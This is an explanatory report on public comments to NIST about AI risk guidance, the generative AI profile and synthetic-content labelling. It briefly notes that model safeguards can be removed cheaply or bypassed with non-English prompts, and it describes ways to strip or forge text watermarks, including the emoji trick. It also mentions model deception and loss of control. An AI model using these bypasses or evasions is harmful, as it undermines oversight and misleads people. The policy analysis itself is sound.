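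That example also shows how hard the idea would be to apply. If the chance of an attack starts at 1%, a 0.1% increase could mean a rise to 1.1% (0.1 percentage points) or to 1.001% (a relative increase of 0.1%). The first increase is 100 times the second, and the example gives no time period for either. Nobody had data on attacks using AI comparable to the decades of operating records that nuclear engineers can draw on. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that the methods were still under development. They suggested starting with broad ranges of likelihood and harm, or with structured surveys of experts, and thought even rough estimates would be informative.

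The Future of Life Institute wanted firmer limits, with NIST setting minimum "red lines" and companies adding their own before each assessment. A company whose project crossed one would have to stop the project or fix the problem. The red lines would cover catastrophic harm and significant risks of fraud, disinformation and defamatory media. They are much harder to draw for the last three, because almost any capable chatbot can write a misleading message.

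The biosecurity groups applied the same approach to the release of model weights. Esvelt and colleagues wanted developers to test each model with its safeguards and again after removing them. If only the version without safeguards crossed a danger threshold, the developer might have to keep the weights private. Pannu and colleagues said that developers should not publicly release a system that would produce new information for creating pandemic viruses until they had changed it or added strong safeguards that further training could not remove. They also cited research showing that people could cheaply remove the safeguards from downloadable models. At least with the safeguards of early 2024, their condition would therefore have ruled out releasing the weights of such a model unless its developer could remove the ability itself.

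Both groups would allow some people to use dangerous tools. Pannu and colleagues said vaccine developers should have access to advanced design tools when the health benefits exceed the risks. Esvelt and colleagues suggested that government agencies could host some models and check who was using them.

### The argument for NIST guidance

The groups' case for these measures rests on roughly four premises:

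1. A few highly capable models may make extreme harm more likely.
2. Developers know the most about these models.
3. The market does not give developers enough reason to test thoroughly or to act on bad results.
4. Public guidance can become a standard of care, meaning the level of caution that courts, customers and regulators expect from a responsible company.

If all four hold, NIST could reduce the danger by describing good tests and good decisions, even though it cannot force anyone to follow its advice.

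The evidence for extreme risk was mostly about the future. Esvelt and colleagues conceded that the models of early 2024 did not seem to increase biological risk significantly, citing RAND's exercise and OpenAI's experiment, and Pannu and colleagues made a similar concession. They were worried because language models and biological design tools were both improving quickly, and language models had begun to help people use the design tools. Apollo Research, like Data & Society, wanted sounder methods and called for a "Science of Evaluations" in what it described as a young field. This uncertainty is a good reason to invest in testing, but it makes any particular threshold harder to justify.

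Other filers partly supported the claim that developers know the most about their models. The Future of Life Institute argued that developers understand a model's training, safeguards and weaknesses, and often keep this information private. BSA agreed in part, but thought deployers knew more about a system in use. Developers also may not know what an attacker could do with a model. Schuett and colleagues warned that dangerous abilities can be unexpected and hard to detect, and IAPS noted that some of the relevant weapons expertise is classified. The claim therefore supports giving developers the main responsibility, but not leaving the testing to them alone.

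The claim about the market is plausible, since people outside the companies would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. Apollo Research added that companies had few incentives to follow voluntary guidance and might doubt that it was worth the cost. But OpenAI had spent six months evaluating GPT-4 before release, though no law required it, and Microsoft described extensive testing of its own. Pannu and colleagues wrote that most leading AI groups had not publicly explained how they approached biosecurity testing. Outsiders therefore could not easily tell whether the companies' testing was enough.

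The groups mostly implied, without arguing it directly, that guidance could become a standard of care. In a negligence case, a court decides whether a company took reasonable care, and published guidance can be evidence of what that care required. The Future of Life Institute wanted strict liability, under which a developer may have to pay for harm even if it was careful. But it also wanted the law to treat a model with inadequate safeguards as a defective product, and NIST's guidance could help a court decide what was adequate. Apollo Research hoped for other incentives, such as easier access to government contracts.

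The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, also saw a use for non-binding measures, but it wanted NIST to build on existing standards. The main danger in relying on guidance is that a careless company could defend itself by pointing out that it had done everything a weak NIST document recommended. Apollo Research worried that the standard for evaluations might end up too low without independent guidance. IAPS suggested that NIST keep its guidance from going out of date by specifying what tests should determine and leaving the methods open.

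### Which models need the most scrutiny

The groups disagreed on how to identify dangerous models. Schuett and colleagues called training compute a good but imperfect proxy for a model's impact, and suggested also counting the people who use the model or are affected by its outputs. They wanted developers of less risky models to face lighter requirements. The American Action Forum reported that developers, firms and civil society groups had objected to giving the government more power over models based on compute thresholds.

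The Future of Life Institute proposed replacing the final "and" with "or" in the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. The order's definition covers only models that are large and general and also perform well at dangerous tasks. Under the institute's version, meeting either condition would be enough. This would add small, specialised models that could help someone make a weapon. It would also add every large general-purpose model, including those with no known dangerous ability. The institute accepted this because such models can have abilities that nobody has noticed yet, but the change would extend scrutiny to many more models than the few that most of the other groups worried about.

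Esvelt and colleagues suggested separate thresholds for different types of biological design tool, based on what each type can do. Apollo Research wanted to sort models partly by their "affordances", meaning the tools, users and opportunities to act that a model has or could realistically get. It wanted evaluators to review an old model again if a company connects it to the web or offers it to millions more people, because the risk may rise even though the training compute has not changed.

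## What civil rights, privacy and consumer groups asked for

Many respondents to NIST's December 2023 request for information worried more about discrimination, fraud, surveillance and false statements about real people than about future catastrophes. They argued that AI systems were already causing these harms, and that a model did not have to be especially advanced to cause them.

EPIC, which submitted *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024), is a research centre in Washington that has sued federal agencies for records about their use of algorithms. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) works on civil rights and civil liberties in the digital world. Public Knowledge (2024) is a consumer advocacy group. Data & Society and the World Privacy Forum, a research group, wrote mainly about how to check AI systems. NIST also lists a joint comment from three music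 industry associations and one from the artist Karla Ortiz.

### Harms that were already happening

EPIC praised NIST for concentrating on current harms "instead of imagined existential threats", and gave many examples of those harms. ChatGPT had listed a law professor among scholars who had sexually harassed someone, although nobody had made such an allegation. Letters of recommendation written by language models tended to undervalue women's qualifications. People had used deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people, to harass former partners and intimidate journalists. Less than two weeks before the comments were due, New Hampshire officials had begun investigating robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice. The Center for American Progress asked NIST to prioritize election risks because a historic number of elections would take place in 2024.

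On fraud, EPIC attached its 2023 report, which estimated that Americans received more than a billion scam robocalls a month and lost nearly $30 billion to them in the year to June 2021. Those losses came before ChatGPT, so they don't show how much AI has added to the problem. EPIC's more direct evidence was a 2021 study in which phishing emails written by GPT-3 worked better than those written by people.

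EPIC saw these harms as extensions of older problems with automated systems, so it wanted NIST to apply its existing framework to generative AI. CDT agreed. It worried that companies would neglect basic risk management in the rush to deal with chatbots, and cited a KPMG survey in which only 19% of organisations thought they had enough in-house expertise to manage AI risks well. EPIC wanted companies to adopt the whole framework and thought they would need strong incentives to do so. Business groups also favoured the framework but wanted room to tailor it.

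Among the safety groups, by contrast, Schuett and colleagues limited their response to dual-use foundation models, IAPS was also most concerned with them, and Pannu and colleagues put pandemics first, partly because of their scale. CDT warned against ranking risks mainly by the number of people harmed, because organisations would then keep underinvesting in addressing harms to marginalised communities. For example, a hiring tool that fails only for a small minority might never rank as a top risk, even if those people encounter it every time they apply for a job.

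EPIC had better evidence than the safety groups that the harms it described were real, since they had already happened. But many of its examples were single incidents from news reports, which do not show how common the harms are. EPIC also gave little reason to dismiss the most severe risks. Its 2023 report described existential risk as robots replacing humans and "ultimately taking over", but the biosecurity groups were worried about people using AI to make weapons, a risk that does not depend on AI taking over.

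### Why red-teaming was not enough

Data & Society called red-teaming a valuable way to find flaws, but said it works best when testers know what kind of flaw they are looking for. It also said outside groups need access to the system, and the company needs a plan and resources to fix what testers find. Even then, it wanted NIST to combine red-teaming with external audits, public consultation and algorithmic impact assessments. In an impact assessment, people from several disciplines report on how introducing or changing a system is likely to affect individuals, communities and society.

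In EPIC's example of recommendation letters, each letter might look fine to a red-teamer, because the bias appears only when someone compares many letters about men and women. That comparison still would not show how much weight employers give the letters, or what a rejected applicant could do about it. An impact assessment can cover those questions before anyone starts using the system.

EPIC modeled these assessments on a draft of the European Union's AI Act. EPIC said an assessment under the draft would describe the system's intended use, the people it was likely to affect and the specific risks to them. It would also set out how humans would oversee the system and what to do if something went wrong.

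Companies accepted part of this argument. Microsoft and OpenAI acknowledged the limits of red-teaming, and BSA supported impact assessments. The bigger disagreement was over who should check the work. BSA defended in-house testing, while EPIC warned that internal procedures without transparency or outside review could make NIST's guidance "meaningless".

Impact assessments can also miss harms. CDT cited research in which even graduate computer science students with strong machine learning backgrounds struggled to identify the harms of particular systems. It therefore wanted NIST to help develop shared lists of possible harms, each matched with a "menu" of safeguards, so that organisations would not have to start from scratch.

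Such lists are easier to use for some systems than for others. CDT pointed out that a tool for scanning résumés may well discriminate but is unlikely to encourage self-harm, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model cannot rule out either. Some studies also found that bias in a general-purpose model carries over into products built on it, but others found that almost all of a product's bias came from fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. Testing only the original model could therefore misjudge the product's bias.

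Data & Society and CDT shared Microsoft's concern that many tests do not measure what people think they measure. Data & Society argued that a benchmark can rank two systems but does little to show whether either suits a particular job. CDT used fairness as an example. A developer might compare how often two groups receive a favourable decision, but that number will not capture everything people mean by fairness. CDT wanted developers to write down the idea they were trying to measure and the exact formula they used, so that others could judge how well the two matched.

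The World Privacy Forum found similar problems in the tools that organisations use to check AI systems, which range from questionnaires to software. It reviewed 18 of these tools in detail and found that seven mentioned or recommended at least one of three measures that researchers had criticised. Two of the measures, SHAP and LIME, explain a complex model's decision by approximating the model with a simpler one, which can be misleading. The third, the "four-fifths rule" from American employment practice, treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's. The forum chose the 18 tools itself, so its result does not show how common the problem is. But governments and international bodies had promoted or catalogued many of them, and could spread a poor method widely.

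CDT also criticised the lack of good tests in languages other than English. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 in other languages by machine-translating an English benchmark, which may miss what native speakers know and how they write. This gap should also worry the safety groups, because researchers had bypassed some English-language safeguards by writing their prompts in another language, and someone seeking help with a weapon could try the same thing.

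### Who should take part in testing

Data & Society wanted historically marginalised communities to help shape generative AI systems before companies release them. It argued that technology often has unexpected effects once people use it, and that the people affected can point out harms that other testers miss. Generative AI makes it easier for them to take part, because anyone who can write a prompt can look for flaws. Data & Society proposed a platform for comparing how different models respond to the same prompt. Researchers could then collect the public's reports and use them to test later models.

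This kind of testing suits problems that many people can recognise, such as stereotypes, abuse and bad advice. It is much less suited to weapons risks, because few members of the public could tell whether instructions for making a pathogen would work, and a public collection of successful prompts could help an attacker. NIST could recommend both public exercises and the long expert simulations that IAPS favoured, as long as it made clear which risks each can test for.

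Some groups commented on how AI affects workers. In the order, the White House wrote that "all workers need a seat at the table, including through collective bargaining". Data & Society wanted labour advocates to be among the experts who assess generative AI, because AI can change how people do their jobs. EPIC objected to the exploitation of workers who label training data. Public Knowledge warned that automation could displace or devalue human labour, but did not suggest how NIST might measure that.

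CDT also wanted public interest groups to have more influence over technical standards. It noted that membership fees keep many of them out of standards bodies, and that a single standard from the International Organization for Standardization can cost more than $200 to read. It suggested that NIST copy or work with Britain's AI Standards Hub, which helps outsiders follow and join standards work.

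### What companies should disclose

Rights groups and safety groups agreed that outsiders should be able to examine AI systems. Data & Society thought the main obstacle was "who gets to audit whom". A business might hire an independent auditor to check a system it has bought, but the auditor would still have to negotiate with the developer for access to the model and its data. Contracts rarely guaranteed that access, and no regulation required it. NIST could not force developers to cooperate, but Data & Society suggested that it could change expectations by drawing up sample access arrangements.

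The safety groups often wanted selected testers to have deep access under strict confidentiality. Rights groups put more emphasis on public disclosure, especially of training data. EPIC wanted developers to disclose where all their data came from, including copyrighted material. It noted that the draft EU law would require developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" record of their training content, so that copyright holders and others could enforce their rights. Artists and musicians cannot easily object to the use of their work if they do not know about it.

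Public Knowledge called for full public disclosure of training data. It thought disclosure would let outsiders examine the data themselves and would be easier for small or open-source developers than writing reports and summaries. It also worried that the largest companies might shape standards in ways that shut out competitors.

However, full disclosure would conflict with privacy. Data taken from the web can include names, addresses and private photographs, and publishing a dataset would spread them further. It might also distribute copyrighted works without permission. Some material should not be public at all. Data & Society noted that LAION-5B, a widely used image dataset, contained child sexual abuse material. Describing the data publicly and giving researchers controlled access would avoid much of this harm, but the description would be harder for outsiders to check.

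CDT distinguished between records for people who build or use AI systems and information for the public. A list of data sources might help outsiders examine how a company collects data, but a business could not use it to find out whether a model's safeguards still work after fine-tuning. CDT wanted detailed, standardised records first, because nobody can check a public statement that isn't backed by good records.

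EPIC's main proposal on privacy was data minimisation, which would require companies to collect, use and keep personal information only as needed for the purpose it was collected for, and to show that they had done so. CDT wanted developers to avoid sources full of identifiable information and to remove details such as Social Security numbers. It also wanted red teams to check whether attackers could extract personal data from a model.

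Data minimisation is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. A developer could call almost any data necessary if the purpose is to build the most capable model possible, but most scraping would break the rule if the purpose is whatever people had in mind when they posted something online. EPIC seemed to prefer a strict reading, since it expected data minimisation to disrupt the business model behind harmful data collection.

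The groups did not expect voluntary guidance to be enough. Public Knowledge saw standards as a step towards enforceable rules, ideally under an independent federal agency with relevant expertise. EPIC wanted NIST's standards to be clear enough for judges and regulators to use. The safety groups similarly hoped that guidance would become a standard of care.

Commenters on the RFI disagreed about which harms count most. The choice matters because a biased hiring tool and a model that helps someone make a virus need different tests and different experts. BSA wanted to divide duties between developers and deployers, while the safety groups placed most of them on developers of the most capable models. The Future of Life Institute thought NIST could set fixed limits, but Microsoft considered the available tests too weak for very prescriptive guidance. Commenters also disagreed about what the government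 may compel, with Public Knowledge seeking enforceable rules and Business Roundtable wanting guidelines that companies could adapt. Companies wanted to protect trade secrets, biosecurity groups wanted to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading, and privacy groups wanted companies to collect less personal data. Concern about collecting personal data also arose over Commerce's plan for identity checks on cloud customers.

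## Which risks and actions the generative AI profile should list

Biden had ordered NIST to write a generative AI companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, and NIST published a draft, NIST AI 600-1, in April 2024. NIST calls the document a "profile", meaning a version of the framework for a particular setting or technology.

NIST lists 82 comments on the draft. The commenters included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Lockheed Martin, the health care company Kaiser Permanente, the group Queer in AI, and Tennessee's attorney general together with 13 states. NIST approved the final version on 25 July 2024, less than eight weeks after comments were due.

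### How the profile works

The framework divides each of its four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) into numbered subcategories, which describe results an organisation should achieve. The final profile, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), first defines 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. It then suggests actions under each relevant subcategory and labels every action with the risks it addresses. Below each group of actions, it lists the kinds of work they apply to, such as development, deployment or oversight.

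One of the 12 risks in the profile is "confabulation", NIST's word for hallucinations that may mislead users. Language models predict which words are likely to come next, so they can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one. NIST warns that a false summary of a patient's records could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

A hospital worried about confabulation could look for the actions with that label. It would set minimum standards that a system must meet before anyone uses it (Govern 1.3, on risk tolerance), check the sources and citations in the system's outputs (Measure 2.5, on validity and reliability), and keep monitoring the system after deployment (Manage 4.1). But the hospital would have to decide how many errors are too many, because NIST does not set a limit.

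### What changed between April and July

The number of risks stayed the same. Murray, Schuett and colleagues (2024), in *Comments on NIST’s Draft Profile on Generative AI*, written by researchers at GovAI, refer to the draft's risks by number, from 1 to 12. The law firm Hogan Lovells also counted 12, although an article on the legal website JD Supra gave 13. NIST added no category and dropped none, but it renamed four:

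| April draft | July final version | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN Information | CBRN Information or Capabilities | The name now covers help with designing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as well as information about them |
| Dangerous or Violent Recommendations | Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Includes hateful and stereotyping content |
| Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization | Harmful Bias or Homogenization | No longer includes toxicity |
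| Environmental | Environmental Impacts | Clearer name |

The other eight risks kept their names: confabulation; data privacy; human-AI configuration (how people and AI systems work together); information integrity (including misinformation and disinformation); information security; intellectual property; obscene, degrading or abusive content; and value chain and component integration (parts and data from other organisations).

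Murray and colleagues pointed out that the draft's categories for toxicity and dangerous recommendations overlapped, since both dealt with undesirable output. They suggested limiting the toxicity category to inequality and discrimination, and NIST's later changes come close to that.

NIST changed the actions much more. Both legal summaries put the number in the draft at more than 400. The final version has 212, with 58 under Govern, 39 under Map, 72 under Measure and 43 under Manage. Some draft actions reappear under new numbers or in different words, but others are gone, including suggestions to:

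- track how many items of training data intellectual property rights cover;
- share data publicly or privately so that others can reproduce results;
- build watermarks, blockchain or similar tracing techniques into AI-generated content; and
- carry out internal audits more often when the technology changes unexpectedly.

NIST also clarified what it meant by "generative AI." In the draft, the term referred mainly to dual-use foundation models. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), a trade association with nearly 400 members, doubted that the order's definition was meant to cover every foundation model. In the final version, the term generally means generative foundation models, with dual-use models as a subcategory.

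### Too many actions and too few priorities

The draft marked some subcategories as "foundational" and described the actions under them as the minimum an organisation should take. SIIA counted more than 315 of these actions. It thought setting such a minimum contradicted NIST's advice, on the same page, that organisations should set priorities according to their own situation. It also worried about the burden on small and medium-sized companies.

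Murray and colleagues had a similar complaint, although they wanted a stricter document than SIIA did. They noted that NIST had labelled most subcategories "foundational", which left several hundred foundational actions. They wanted NIST to mark each action as "core" or "non-core", and to sort actions by how mature an organisation and the necessary technology had to be. For example, many developers did not yet have an internal audit team, and some ways of tracing AI-generated content needed further development. Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, also wanted a more usable document (Gamboa, 2024, *Credo AI's Comments on NIST’s Risk Management Framework GenAI Profile*).

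NIST roughly halved the list of actions and removed the "foundational" label. These changes dealt with SIIA's objection to the long list of minimum actions but did not give Murray and colleagues the short list of essentials they wanted. A company with time for only twenty actions still has to choose them itself. NIST advises it to consider how severe and likely each harm is, which is sensible but requires expertise that a small company may lack.

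The number of actions for each risk is a poor guide to how much the risk matters. About a third of the 212 actions are labeled "Information Integrity", while only four are labeled for environmental impacts. NIST explains that its public working group concentrated on governance, testing before deployment, tracing where content came from, and disclosing incidents. Many of the information integrity actions are about tracing content, so their number reflects the group's focus more than the severity of the risk.

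### Who should carry out the actions

BSA (2024) repeated its request that NIST match recommended practices to each organisation's role. SIIA explained that the draft's task lists did not do this because a category such as "Governance and Oversight" covers both companies that design AI systems and companies that only use them. Designers often cannot monitor a system after its release, and users usually cannot document its training data. SIIA added that a company using a custom-built model internally faces different risks from one that offers a model to the public.

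NIST did little about this in the final version. NIST still warns that actions relevant to developers may not apply to deployers, and leaves organisations to work out which ones apply to them. One action under Manage 3.2 calls for records of a pre-trained model's training data, settings and training time. NIST lists the tasks for that subcategory as deployment, operation and monitoring, and work by third parties. A business that rents access to a model can't write the training records unless the developer gives it the information.

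NIST could have added a column marking each action "developer", "deployer" or "both". Dividing the actions this way would have been difficult, because one company may build a model, adapt someone else's and use both. But even an imperfect column would have helped more than leaving every reader to sort through 212 actions.

### How much evidence a risk needs

NIST limited the final profile to risks supported by some empirical evidence. It excluded "speculative risks" that might come from more advanced systems, and said future versions could add to the list.

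This excluded the risks that most worried some safety groups. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, wanted a separate category for misalignment. MIRI's *Comments on NIST AI RMF* (2024) define misalignment as a mismatch between an AI system's objectives or behaviour and what humans value, intend or expect. Murray and colleagues proposed six more risks: loss of control, persuasion and deception, accidents, collective failure, job losses from automation, and election interference.

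NIST made none of these a category, although it discusses some of them elsewhere. It briefly mentions effects on labour markets and describes "algorithmic monocultures", in which many employers or lenders rely on the same model and so make the same mistakes. Murray and colleagues had used a similar example to explain collective failure: if many employers use a model biased against one group, people in that group may be at a disadvantage wherever they apply.

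Deception by models became less prominent in the final profile. Murray and colleagues described the draft's category for human-AI configuration as covering both people's aversion to automation and models' ability to deceive, which they thought were too different to manage as one risk. NIST kept the aversion in its final definition, along with over-reliance and emotional entanglement, but left out deception by models. It mentions deception briefly under confabulation, where it notes that a language model could falsely claim to be human.

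Requiring evidence is reasonable for a document that organisations are supposed to use straight away, since every extra risk takes time and money to manage. But NIST applied the rule unevenly. It kept weapons risks on the list even though it wrote that recent studies had found "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries" from language models, and its discussion of those risks begins with what generative AI may do "in the future". Murray and colleagues also cited research on deception, so that risk was not purely speculative. Biden's order had named evasion of human control as one of its three examples of what makes a model dangerous.

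The difference may be that experiments like OpenAI's and RAND's could measure how much a model helps with weapons, while no comparable test existed for loss of control. The lack of a test would be a good reason to suggest fewer or more tentative actions on loss of control, but a weaker reason to leave it out. If NIST waits for strong evidence of such a risk, that evidence could come from a serious accident.

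EPIC (2024) objected for a different reason. It wanted NIST to treat the risks of generative AI as extensions of general AI risks, and to focus on who gets hurt and how. SIIA also preferred to build on the framework, which has no fixed list of risks. The framework describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as safety, privacy and fairness, and SIIA showed that all 12 of the draft's risks except environmental harm fitted under at least one. SIIA thought using these characteristics would spare NIST from constantly updating its list and make it easier to coordinate with other countries.

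NIST kept its list but matched each risk to the relevant characteristics. These labels are not very informative, because 10 of the 12 risks are labeled "Safe" and one, value chain and component integration, has all seven labels.

### Copyright and training data

A consumer group and a software industry association both wanted NIST to be less cautious about copyrighted training data. BSA asked NIST to enable "full legal use" of data for training, including copyrighted and personal data. Public Knowledge gave a more detailed argument:

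1. Copyright violations cause mainly economic harm, while other risks on NIST's list threaten people's safety or rights.
2. Copyright holders can sue for damages fixed in law, so AI companies already have a strong reason to take the risk seriously and can estimate its cost.
3. Few laws give companies a similar incentive to reduce things like bias or misinformation.
4. Companies may therefore pay too much attention to copyright, and may avoid useful training data. A model that learns from a narrower range of sources could be more biased.

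The point about incentives is persuasive, but Public Knowledge probably overstated how predictable the legal risk was. SIIA noted that federal courts and the Copyright Office were still working through many of the issues. Three music industry associations also commented on the draft, and musicians might not agree that losing control of their work is only an economic harm. Public Knowledge acknowledged this kind of harm but thought American copyright law was poorly suited to addressing it.

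NIST did not add the warning Public Knowledge wanted about focusing too much on copyright, but it made several related changes. In the draft, NIST told organisations to use trusted training data that was "licensed or open source". Public Knowledge objected that neither label settles whether a particular use is legal, and suggested a legal review. In the final version, NIST calls for "appropriate diligence" on whether the use of proprietary or sensitive data complies with the law.

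In another draft action, NIST asked organisations to compile and communicate statistics on intellectual property infringement, among other things. Public Knowledge wanted the infringement described as "alleged", because copyright holders sometimes make false or exaggerated claims. NIST instead asked for statistics on "actual" violations and dropped the request to communicate them. Both wordings guard against counting unproven claims as facts, but under NIST's, a company may have to judge claims against itself.

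### Did the comments cause the changes?

NIST says that public comments informed the profile, but it does not explain which comments led to which revisions. The best evidence is therefore how closely a revision matches a request. Four examples show how much this varies:

| Request | Revision | Strength of the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues found nothing on different ways of releasing a model and asked for an action on it | A new action under Manage 1.3 tells organisations to consider different approaches | Very strong |
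| Public Knowledge wanted NIST to cut or revise the end of a passage on copyright, which seemed to imply a right to payment for journalism | The discussion of copyright now stops where Public Knowledge said the problem began | Strong |
| SIIA and BSA wanted weaker or different recommendations on outside audits | "Independent external audits" became "independent external evaluations" | Fairly strong |
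| Murray and colleagues suggested three ways to group the risks | A footnote offers one possible grouping | Weak |

The first example is the most convincing because NIST used the same phrase as Murray and colleagues, "leveraging a staged release approach". The final version also links to a 2023 paper by Solaiman that Murray and colleagues had recommended on the subject. In a staged release, a developer gives a few people access first and expands access gradually, to find problems before everyone has the model.

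The copyright passage ends exactly where Public Knowledge's comment suggested. Other commenters may have objected to the same words, so Public Knowledge may not have been the only cause of the change.

Commenters disagreed about audits. SIIA argued that methods for auditing AI were not yet standardised and that an audit could expose trade secrets or sensitive data. It wanted NIST to suggest audits, not present them as essential. Murray and colleagues wanted more outside checking, including of how a company manages risk overall. NIST's new wording favours the associations, because "evaluation" can mean a test of a model and doesn't commit a company to opening its procedures to an auditor. But another action calls for independent assessments in proportion to the risk.

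The footnote in the fourth example divides the risks into technical faults, misuse by people, and effects on society. This resembles one of the groupings that Murray and colleagues suggested, but a better explanation is the international scientific report, published by the British government, that NIST credits. NIST had also asked the public for ideas on grouping the risks, so it was already considering the change.

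Murray and colleagues may have influenced other actions. They asked for dedicated protections for whistleblowers, whom the draft mentioned only in a list of existing company policies to update. The final version suggests protecting people who report illegal conduct or a well-substantiated danger to the public. Murray and colleagues also repeated Schuett and colleagues' February call for safety policies that tie a developer's decisions to its test results. NIST suggests that companies make a test plan before developing highly capable models, and that they have a plan to halt a system that poses an unacceptable risk.

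However, under the profile each company still decides which risks are unacceptable, a problem the Future of Life Institute had criticised in the original framework in February. NIST also did not adopt the proposals from Murray and colleagues for a board committee on AI risk and a senior executive responsible for managing it.

### The profile since 2024

The revocation of Biden's order did not end the profile, which is still voluntary. In 2024 NIST expected to add risks and actions as evidence accumulated. But in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump White House told NIST to revise the AI Risk Management Framework and remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

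That instruction concerned the framework, but similar cuts to the profile would affect at least three of its 12 risks: information integrity, environmental impacts, and harmful bias or homogenization. NIST organised all 212 of the profile's actions around the framework's subcategories, so any change to those subcategories could also leave it out of date.

NIST has continued to publish drafts on AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applied a different NIST framework to AI and was open for comment until January 2026. In July 2026 NIST released draft templates for the documents that AI developers publish about their systems, and took comments until September. Neither draft carries out the Action Plan's instruction, and there is no clear sign that NIST had issued a revised AI Risk Management Framework by early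 December 2026. The July 2024 profile therefore appears to be the current version.

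## Labelling synthetic content and securing model development

NIST's other three drafts from April 2024 dealt with synthetic content, the security of AI models during development, and international standards. In *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), NIST surveys technical methods without telling companies which to use. NIST lists 48 comments on the draft, from companies with their own tools for tracing content, such as Adobe and Truepic, and from privacy groups, child protection groups and the music industry. NIST approved the final version on 18 November 2024.

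The report covers several ways to learn where content came from. A creator can attach a record of its provenance (its origin and history). A developer can hide a signal in its model's output. If neither exists, someone can examine the content for signs that AI generated it.

### Provenance metadata

Metadata is information stored with a file. A photograph's metadata might include the time, the place, the camera and any later edits. Anyone who can edit the file can usually change this information too, so some systems protect it with a digital signature:

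1. The camera or editing program computes a short code, called a hash, from the image and its metadata.
2. It signs the hash with a secret key.
3. Anyone can use a matching public key to check that neither the image nor the metadata has changed since.
4. A trusted organisation, called a certificate authority, confirms who owns the key.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a free specification that works this way. Each program that edits a file can add to the file's history.

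As NIST explains in the final version, a signature shows who vouched for the metadata, but not that the metadata is true. A dishonest person can sign a false statement, and a camera can sign a photograph that its own software has altered with AI. Thieves might also extract a camera's secret key, which must be stored in the camera because it often works offline.

A more common problem is that social media platforms often strip metadata from uploaded files, partly to protect privacy. Freelance photographers and eyewitnesses may also lack the tools to sign their work. A missing record is therefore weak evidence that a photograph is fake, and would be suspicious only if almost everyone used the system.

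In research that NIST cites, people trusted honest media less when they saw that its provenance information was incomplete than when they saw none.

### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content itself, so it can survive when a platform strips the metadata. Some watermarks are visible logos, and others are changes too small for people to notice, such as adjustments to the colour of certain pixels. Compressing or cropping an image can destroy simple invisible watermarks. Sturdier methods spread the signal across the whole image, or build a pattern into the random noise that many image generators start from.

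Text is harder to watermark because readers can notice even one changed word. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. One common method uses the preceding tokens to divide the model's vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, then makes the model more likely to choose green tokens. The lists change at every step, so readers don't notice the watermark, but a detector can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens.

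If half the vocabulary is green at each step, a 200-token text without a watermark would contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. A text with 150 green tokens is seven standard deviations above the average, so it almost certainly has the watermark. But a 20-token text with the same proportion, 15 green tokens, is weak evidence, because at least that many would occur by chance about one time in fifty. The method therefore needs long texts. It also needs some freedom in wording, which is missing when a model completes "1 + 1 =".

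People can remove watermarks in several ways. They can have another model paraphrase the text, which greatly reduces detection for short texts but, in practical settings, reduces it only slightly for texts longer than about 400 words. They can also ask the model to put an emoji between words, then delete the emojis. The software chose its green lists with the emojis in place, so the detector can't reconstruct the lists without them. For images, attackers can add random noise and then use AI to clean it up, which often removes the watermark too.

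The opposite problem is forgery, which could make a company's model look responsible for something it did not produce. In one experiment that NIST describes, researchers generated text with their own model, and detectors attributed it to someone else's model 80% of the time. An attacker can also add a few offensive words to text with a real watermark, and the detector will still recognise the watermark.

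If anyone can run a detector, an attacker can keep changing a fake until it passes. But if only the developer can run it, everyone else has to trust the developer and may need a different detector for each company's model. Neither approach helps much with open-weight models, whose users can usually turn off the watermarking software.

### Detection without a watermark

Detectors can also look for traces that AI leaves behind, such as shadows that do not match the light, odd patterns in the pixels or unusually predictable wording. They work best on content from the generators they were trained on. Two studies from 2022 and 2023 tested image detectors on content from other generators and reported accuracy of 50% to 62% and 61% to 70%. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time if half the images were synthetic. Those results are too old to show how well detectors work on images made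 in 2026, but developers keep releasing new generators that existing detectors were not trained on.

Even a fairly good detector can be wrong about most of the content it flags. NIST asks whether it would be enough to catch 80% of synthetic content while wrongly flagging 1% of authentic content. If 100 of 10,000 images were synthetic, such a detector would correctly flag 80 of them and wrongly flag 99 authentic images.

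A platform might accept that error rate if staff check every flagged image, but a school should not punish a student on such evidence. NIST notes that schools have wrongly accused students of cheating because of text detectors, and that these detectors are more likely to flag English text by non-native speakers. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Comment on NIST AI 100-4* (2024) similarly warns that most audio detectors were designed for English, so they might mistake genuine speech in other languages for AI-generated audio.

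### The privacy of people who create content

A signed provenance record could make a protester's video more convincing but also reveal where the protester was standing. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a nonprofit that works on data protection, warned that provenance records can expose personal information to people the creator didn't mean to share it with, as can watermarks that contain personal data. It also acknowledged that provenance records can protect privacy, for example by making it easier to check whether companies follow people's privacy preferences.

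In the draft, NIST discussed privacy as an issue for metadata but did not list it among the main issues for watermarks. The final version has a separate section on watermarks and privacy. NIST is most concerned about hidden watermarks that carry information about the user, because they are hard to remove and the user may not know about them.

The Future of Privacy Forum also asked how provenance systems would fit with a person's right to "control or delete" their data. In the final version, NIST says people will have more privacy if they can "control or delete" their metadata across different systems. The shared wording and the new section on watermarks are good evidence that this comment influenced the report. NIST did not take up the forum's request to consider immersive technologies such as virtual reality, where impersonation might be more convincing.

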